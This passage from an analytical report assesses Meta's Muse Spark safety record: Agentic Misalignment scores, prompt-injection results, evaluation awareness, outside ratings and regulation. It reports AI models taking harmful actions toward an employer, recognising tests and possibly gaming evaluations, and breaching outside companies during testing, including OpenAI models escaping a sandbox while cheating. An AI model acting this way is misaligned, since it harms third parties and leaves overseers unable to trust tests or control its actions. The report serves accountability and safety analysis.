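| Agentic Misalignment, % harmful | At most 50 | 47.7 | Not in scorecard | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

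The MASK limit is very easy to meet. A model could lie in 60% of the trials and still pass, and every model in the comparison passed, including Gemini, which scored less than half as high as Muse Spark. Muse Spark's score of 89.1 is good regardless of the limit.

The Agentic Misalignment result is more troubling. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of trials, which met Meta's limit of 50% even though two competitors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached zero. The margin was only 2.3 points, small enough that chance could have affected whether the model passed. Meta announced the framework containing the limits on the day it released the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose 50% before or after seeing the result.

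Meta argues that the score mattered little for the product it was launching. Muse Spark ran a chat assistant, without the tools or independence that the test assumes. Meta also rates loss of control by combining what a model tends to do with what it can do, and it found that Muse Spark lacked the necessary abilities. The model could not sustain long, creative research, so it would not speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to test it. It also struggled to pursue a hidden aim alongside its assigned task without doing the task noticeably worse. On those grounds, "moderate or lower" was a reasonable rating in April.

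But a rating that depends on the model's inability may no longer hold once the model improves, and the Cybench scores changed a lot in three months. Meta needed the tendency itself to improve before it gave the model more independence, and by July the harmful share had fallen to 1.1%. The July version was also much better at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. On the AgentDojo test, these attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 11.9%. Meta had made these large improvements by the time it gave developers the tools that made the failures dangerous.

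Testing a model can also be dangerous. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) mentions a Meta model that breached another company during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access. The April and July ratings concern whether Meta can trust its tests and monitor its models in use, so an incident like this would not contradict either rating.

### A model that recognises tests

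Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark before its release. It found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark wrote that it might be under evaluation in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones.

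Meta then checked whether this awareness changed the model's behavior, and found evidence that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release, and they mainly involved outside tests with public materials. On the internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that it was deliberately underperforming.

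These results cast little doubt on the chemical, biological and cybersecurity ratings. To lower those ratings, a model would have to hide what it can do, and Meta rated Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk anyway. The results cast more doubt on the tests of honesty and loyalty, because a model that recognises such a test only has to behave well until it ends. Recognising a test would normally raise a model's score, so bad results, such as Muse Spark's 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, are more trustworthy than good ones.

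The later 1.1% is harder to interpret. Meta may have trained the model not to harm its employer, but the model may also have recognised a well-known public test, since Muse Spark mentioned its suspicions most often on public tests. Between April and July, its score on a Google DeepMind test of situational awareness, a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. The improvement may still be real, but a new, private version of the test about harming an employer would provide stronger evidence than another good score on the old one.

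Apollo's finding may be partly reassuring, because Muse Spark may write down its suspicions more often than other models rather than be unusually good at spotting tests. When Meta asked models directly whether they were in a test, Muse Spark scored 42.9, about the same as GPT-5.4 and far below Gemini's 90.4. Written suspicions help researchers, who can read them. A model that noticed tests just as often but wrote nothing about them would look better on Apollo's measure and be harder to study.

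Other developers have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from one set of behaviour tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview considered that it was being tested. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and acting with little supervision. The institute concludes that test results are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. This applies especially to Meta's framework, which treats loss of control partly as the loss of reliable tests.

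Meta acknowledges in a footnote to the April report that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone could not rule this out. In the report, Meta claims only that its evaluations "most likely" reflect what the model can do. It was less careful on launch day, when it wrote that they "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy to pose such risks.

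### Does Meta have an alignment agenda?

If tests of behaviour cannot settle whether a model is safe, Meta needs research that goes beyond testing. The company has some elements of a public alignment agenda, which would state the problems it has not solved and describe a programme for solving them, with named people and published papers.

An alignment team produces the preparedness reports and also handles risk testing and red teaming (attacking Meta's own model to find its weaknesses). Summer Yue and Nathaniel Li are the contacts. The framework gives the Director of Alignment and Risk a formal role in release decisions. In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues from Virtue AI, an AI security company. Wang told Axios in September that Meta had "meaningfully increased" its investment in safety and alignment and, unlike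 its rivals, had not needed to pause any work.

Meta says it used to teach its models how to handle one kind of situation at a time, which was hard to scale. For Muse Spark, it turned its guidelines into testable principles and trained the model on the reasons behind the rules, which should help the model apply them better in cases nobody foresaw. In July, Meta tested this by checking how well the model kept to its principles when two of them conflicted and when the situation was unlike those in its training.

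This is alignment research, though so far it mostly serves the product. The guidelines Meta listed in April cover content, conversation, answer quality and the treatment of different viewpoints. Even if a model learns to explain a rule about medical advice and follow it reliably, that does not show whether the same training would restrain a system far more capable than its trainers.

Meta's testing is also broader than its limits suggest. Before the first release, its researchers used PropensityBench, a set of tests developed under the University of Maryland's leadership, to see how Muse Spark behaved under simulated workplace pressure, as UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes. In July they also interviewed the model about its own training. The preparedness reports are substantial research publications and should be counted among Meta's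 alignment papers, but they consist mostly of measurement.

In April Meta judged Muse Spark's behaviour against what it called an "internal behavior specification". Meta has promised a public model spec, which would let outsiders check whether the tests cover everything Meta says it wants from its models. The spec would describe the intended result, but not how to achieve it in more capable systems.

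The weakest parts are Meta's statement of problems and its research programme. Meta does name hard problems, including evaluation awareness and the possibility of a model that games the whole evaluation, but they are scattered through its reports. The framework's general research list covers evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, which help to catch a misaligned model or limit the damage it does. They help much less with giving a model the right goals in the first place, or with checking those goals without relying on the model's behaviour. On this evidence, Meta has an alignment team and a serious testing programme, but its framework and reports do not amount to a research agenda.

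Whether a company publishes a research plan doesn't show whether its research is good. Meta's improvements between April and July are better evidence of its competence than a published plan would be. A plan would be most useful if it explained how Meta distinguishes a model that is honest from one that is honest only during tests, which those improvements don't show.

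## What outside raters, testers and governments report

Most of the evidence so far comes from Meta. The best-known outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index*, a report card from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The fourth edition (2026) grades nine developers.

FLI's staff collect public evidence on 37 indicators, which range from a company's tests for dangerous capabilities to its treatment of whistleblowers. They also send each company a 35-question survey, which Meta and four other companies answered in 2026. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six domains, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. FLI averages their grades within each domain and then across the domains. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the latest grades cannot reflect Muse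 Spark 1.1 or the open-weight release.

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, another D that winter, and a D+ in 2026.

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade and score | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Rank | Fifth of seven | Sixth of eight | Fourth of nine |
| Risk assessment | D | D | D+ |
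| Current harms | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D+ |

Meta rose to fourth place mostly because other companies' scores fell. It would have come fourth in 2026 even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had both been just ahead of it, dropped below 0.9. Google DeepMind, in third place, scored 2.01. FLI seems to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, since xAI's 0.65 earned an F although a D- is worth 0.7. By that rule, Meta reached its new grade of D+ by only 0.02 points. Still, Meta improved in four of the six domains.

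### What the experts credited and faulted

Meta got its best grade for its safety framework, which the reviewers praised for its "strong threat modeling". They also credited Meta for running and commissioning more tests than before, and for bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that cover catastrophic risks. They noticed that Meta's attitude to the dangers of advanced AI changed after its leadership reshuffle.

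The reviewers mainly objected that the framework narrows the risks it covers, leaves thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over deployment. They also counted Meta among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause. The complaint about thresholds is slightly overstated, since Meta publishes illustrative limits for some tests, though a limit as easy as 40% honesty hardly resolves it. Their finding that the framework is inadequate on chemical and biological risks is harder to understand, because it has covered those risks from the start and Meta rated Muse Spark "high" for them.

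Meta's grade for current harms fell, perhaps partly because FLI had added indicators on serious incidents and military use. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. These examples reflect Meta's conduct as an owner of social networks more than they reflect TBD Lab's models, but they are still relevant because Meta also decides how children will encounter those models.

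On governance, the reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. This criticism is serious because Meta's framework promises employees a protected way to report breaches, and employees deciding whether to use it will look at what happened to earlier critics.

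Information sharing was weak because, as of early June, Meta had published neither its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) nor the model spec it had promised.

Meta's F for existential safety covers its plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its research, and its support for outside researchers. The experts welcomed Meta's new provisions on loss of control as a constructive attempt, but judged the industry's attempts collectively "entirely inadequate". No company scored above D+ in this category. The grade is consistent with Meta's lack of a published alignment agenda, though Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish far more research, did only modestly better.

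### SaferAI's narrower test

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, grades only the companies' written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who found the frameworks' commitments vague, scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention a practice and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

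SaferAI gave Meta a score of 21%, fourth behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and the Emirati company G42 (24%). The median score was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose an ambitious standard. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

The 21% score is for Meta's 2025 framework. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to FLI, so the older score should not serve as a grade for the current rules. The older rating is still useful as a list of what the 2025 framework lacked.

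Meta did best on risk modelling, scoring 41%, the highest of the twelve, because it had published concrete threat scenarios. It did worst on governance, at 15%. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), whose criterion scores follow SaferAI's scheme, helps explain the low governance score. It gave Meta 75% for its rules on whether to proceed with a model, but 10% for its procedures for escalating incidents and 0% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. The institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gave Meta 0% for looking for risks that nobody had yet listed. On risk tolerance, the most harm a company is prepared to accept, the institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave Meta 90% for a description in words and 0% for one in numbers.

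The 2026 framework adds a Director of Alignment and Risk, which partly addresses this concern. SaferAI might still not be satisfied, because the director depends on Wang for his resources.

It is hard to tell from these ratings how much Meta has improved. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Meta 22% in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier, and Semafor noted that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had previously scored twice as high. But in its first round, in October 2024, SaferAI rated all of a company's public documents, while in later rounds it rated only the framework. Meta had not yet written a framework in October 2024, so some of the gain came from having one, and some may have come from the change in method.

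Meta's document didn't change between the July 2025 scores and SaferAI's later paper, but its scores fell from 33% to 23% on identifying risks and from 36% to 27% on analysing them. Several researchers checked every score in the paper, but they acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree. Since scores on a single dimension shifted by about ten points, Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind means very little.

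### How far to trust the grades

SaferAI and FLI broadly agree that Meta describes its threat scenarios better than most companies, but that it does not quantify its risk tolerance and nobody independent of the model's builders has clear authority to stop a release. Their ratings are not fully separate, however, because FLI grades safety frameworks itself but uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

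The raters disagree about Google DeepMind, which FLI places well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to scope: SaferAI looks only at explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind's framework contains more discretionary wording, while other raters also credit research and model cards. Scope explains only part of the gap, because experts using much the same criteria also reached different judgments. FLI's experts grade frameworks as a separate domain, and in winter 2025, while Meta's old framework was still in force, they gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

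Neither rating measures how safe a model is. A company could set a threshold too high to catch any dangerous model and still earn SaferAI's points for having one. FLI cannot verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Both methods favour companies that publish a lot, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. This bias is tolerable when judging whether outsiders can hold Meta to account, since they need to see its rules to do so, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who reads a D+ as an estimate of danger.

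FLI also takes a side in the debate over AI safety. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of FLI's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Meta, which named a division after superintelligence, was unlikely to do well on that indicator. The effect on its grade is probably small, because this is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. FLI's choice of indicators and experts affects the grade more, though the text of Meta's framework mostly supports the experts' complaints about it.

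Meta does not appear to have published a reply to either rating.

### Outside testing, and a test that went wrong

Outside testers of Muse Spark included Apollo Research and Irregular, a security company that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular's undated report, *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, covers the first Muse Spark, not version 1.1.

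Irregular tested Muse Spark on two private sets of tests. One consists of separate tasks in network security, finding and exploiting software flaws, and avoiding detection. Muse Spark reliably solved the straightforward tasks and solved four of the six hardest at least once. The other set, CyScenarioBench, tests longer attacks. Muse Spark could explore a target and sometimes get a first foothold, but it did worse when it had to plan over many steps. Irregular concluded that the model might help a skilled operator with narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat. It considered this consistent with Meta's assessment.

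Irregular's agreement with Meta carries some weight because Irregular wrote its own tests, and Meta's model could not have learned them from public sources. But Irregular was also announcing a new collaboration with Meta, which makes its support less independent. FLI's reviewers found almost no truly independent review of safety tests at any developer.

Irregular was also the contractor for the test in which a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026 and said that Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, according to The Next Web (2026). In the remarks that Cyber Daily quotes, Irregular did not dispute this and said that Anthropic had already disclosed the same problem with the test environment. It also said that the incident did not involve a "sophisticated cyber action" or an escape from the sandbox, the isolated space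 for the test.

Irregular was therefore responsible for the immediate mistake, but Meta was still responsible for how closely it supervised a test of its own model's hacking ability. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who was surprised that the three companies had not watched their models in real time. It also reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found that Claude models had hacked three organisations.

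OpenAI's models overcame a barrier, whereas Irregular says the barrier was missing in Meta's case. The Meta accident is therefore weaker evidence that a model can defeat containment, but it is strong evidence that a model can do damage without being an expert attacker. Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real company even though it failed almost all of CyScenarioBench. Tests built around long, difficult attacks can miss the harm that a mediocre attacker does to a poorly defended target.

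US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg on 7 August, asking for answers within a month. She requested a timeline of the incident and the model's full instructions. She also asked who at Meta may approve tests with weaker refusals, whether anyone monitored this test as it ran, and whether any Meta model had done something similar before. These questions are useful because they separate Irregular's mistake from Meta's supervision. Meta had told Osmonbekov that it would publish "a full retrospective" once it had the facts. Four months later, neither that retrospective nor a reply to the senator appears to be public.

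### Brussels and Washington

Meta has been slower than its competitors to accept government oversight of its models. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

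Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Meta had published its framework five months earlier, so writing one cannot have been the obstacle. Signing would have meant letting the office judge that framework against criteria Meta had not chosen. Kaplan's objection may be sound for other parts of the code, which also covers subjects such as copyright.

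It is unclear whether Meta has since reconsidered refusing the code, but the Act still applies to it and requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Meta has published one for Muse Spark and last updated it on 8 July 2026. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an outside evaluation, scored the summary at about 72 for transparency and 48 for usefulness.

California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives the wording of Meta's framework some legal weight, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with Meta's spending on infrastructure.

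In June 2026, the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review of their abilities and vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would review the models. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to share their models with the center. Kuo reported in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (2026) that Meta was the only major US developer without a formal agreement and that its negotiations with the department were tense. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to the title of Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

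It is not publicly clear whether it did. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without that document, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are, so they would learn less from a signature than they might expect.

Meta did sign a broader agreement at the end of September, after a meeting with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". FLI had recommended in July that Meta set up a way to audit its framework, and a competent auditor with access to internal records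 could check much of what the raters have to take on trust. But the commitment is morally rather than legally binding, so Meta could abandon it as easily as it deleted the word "stop" from its own rules.
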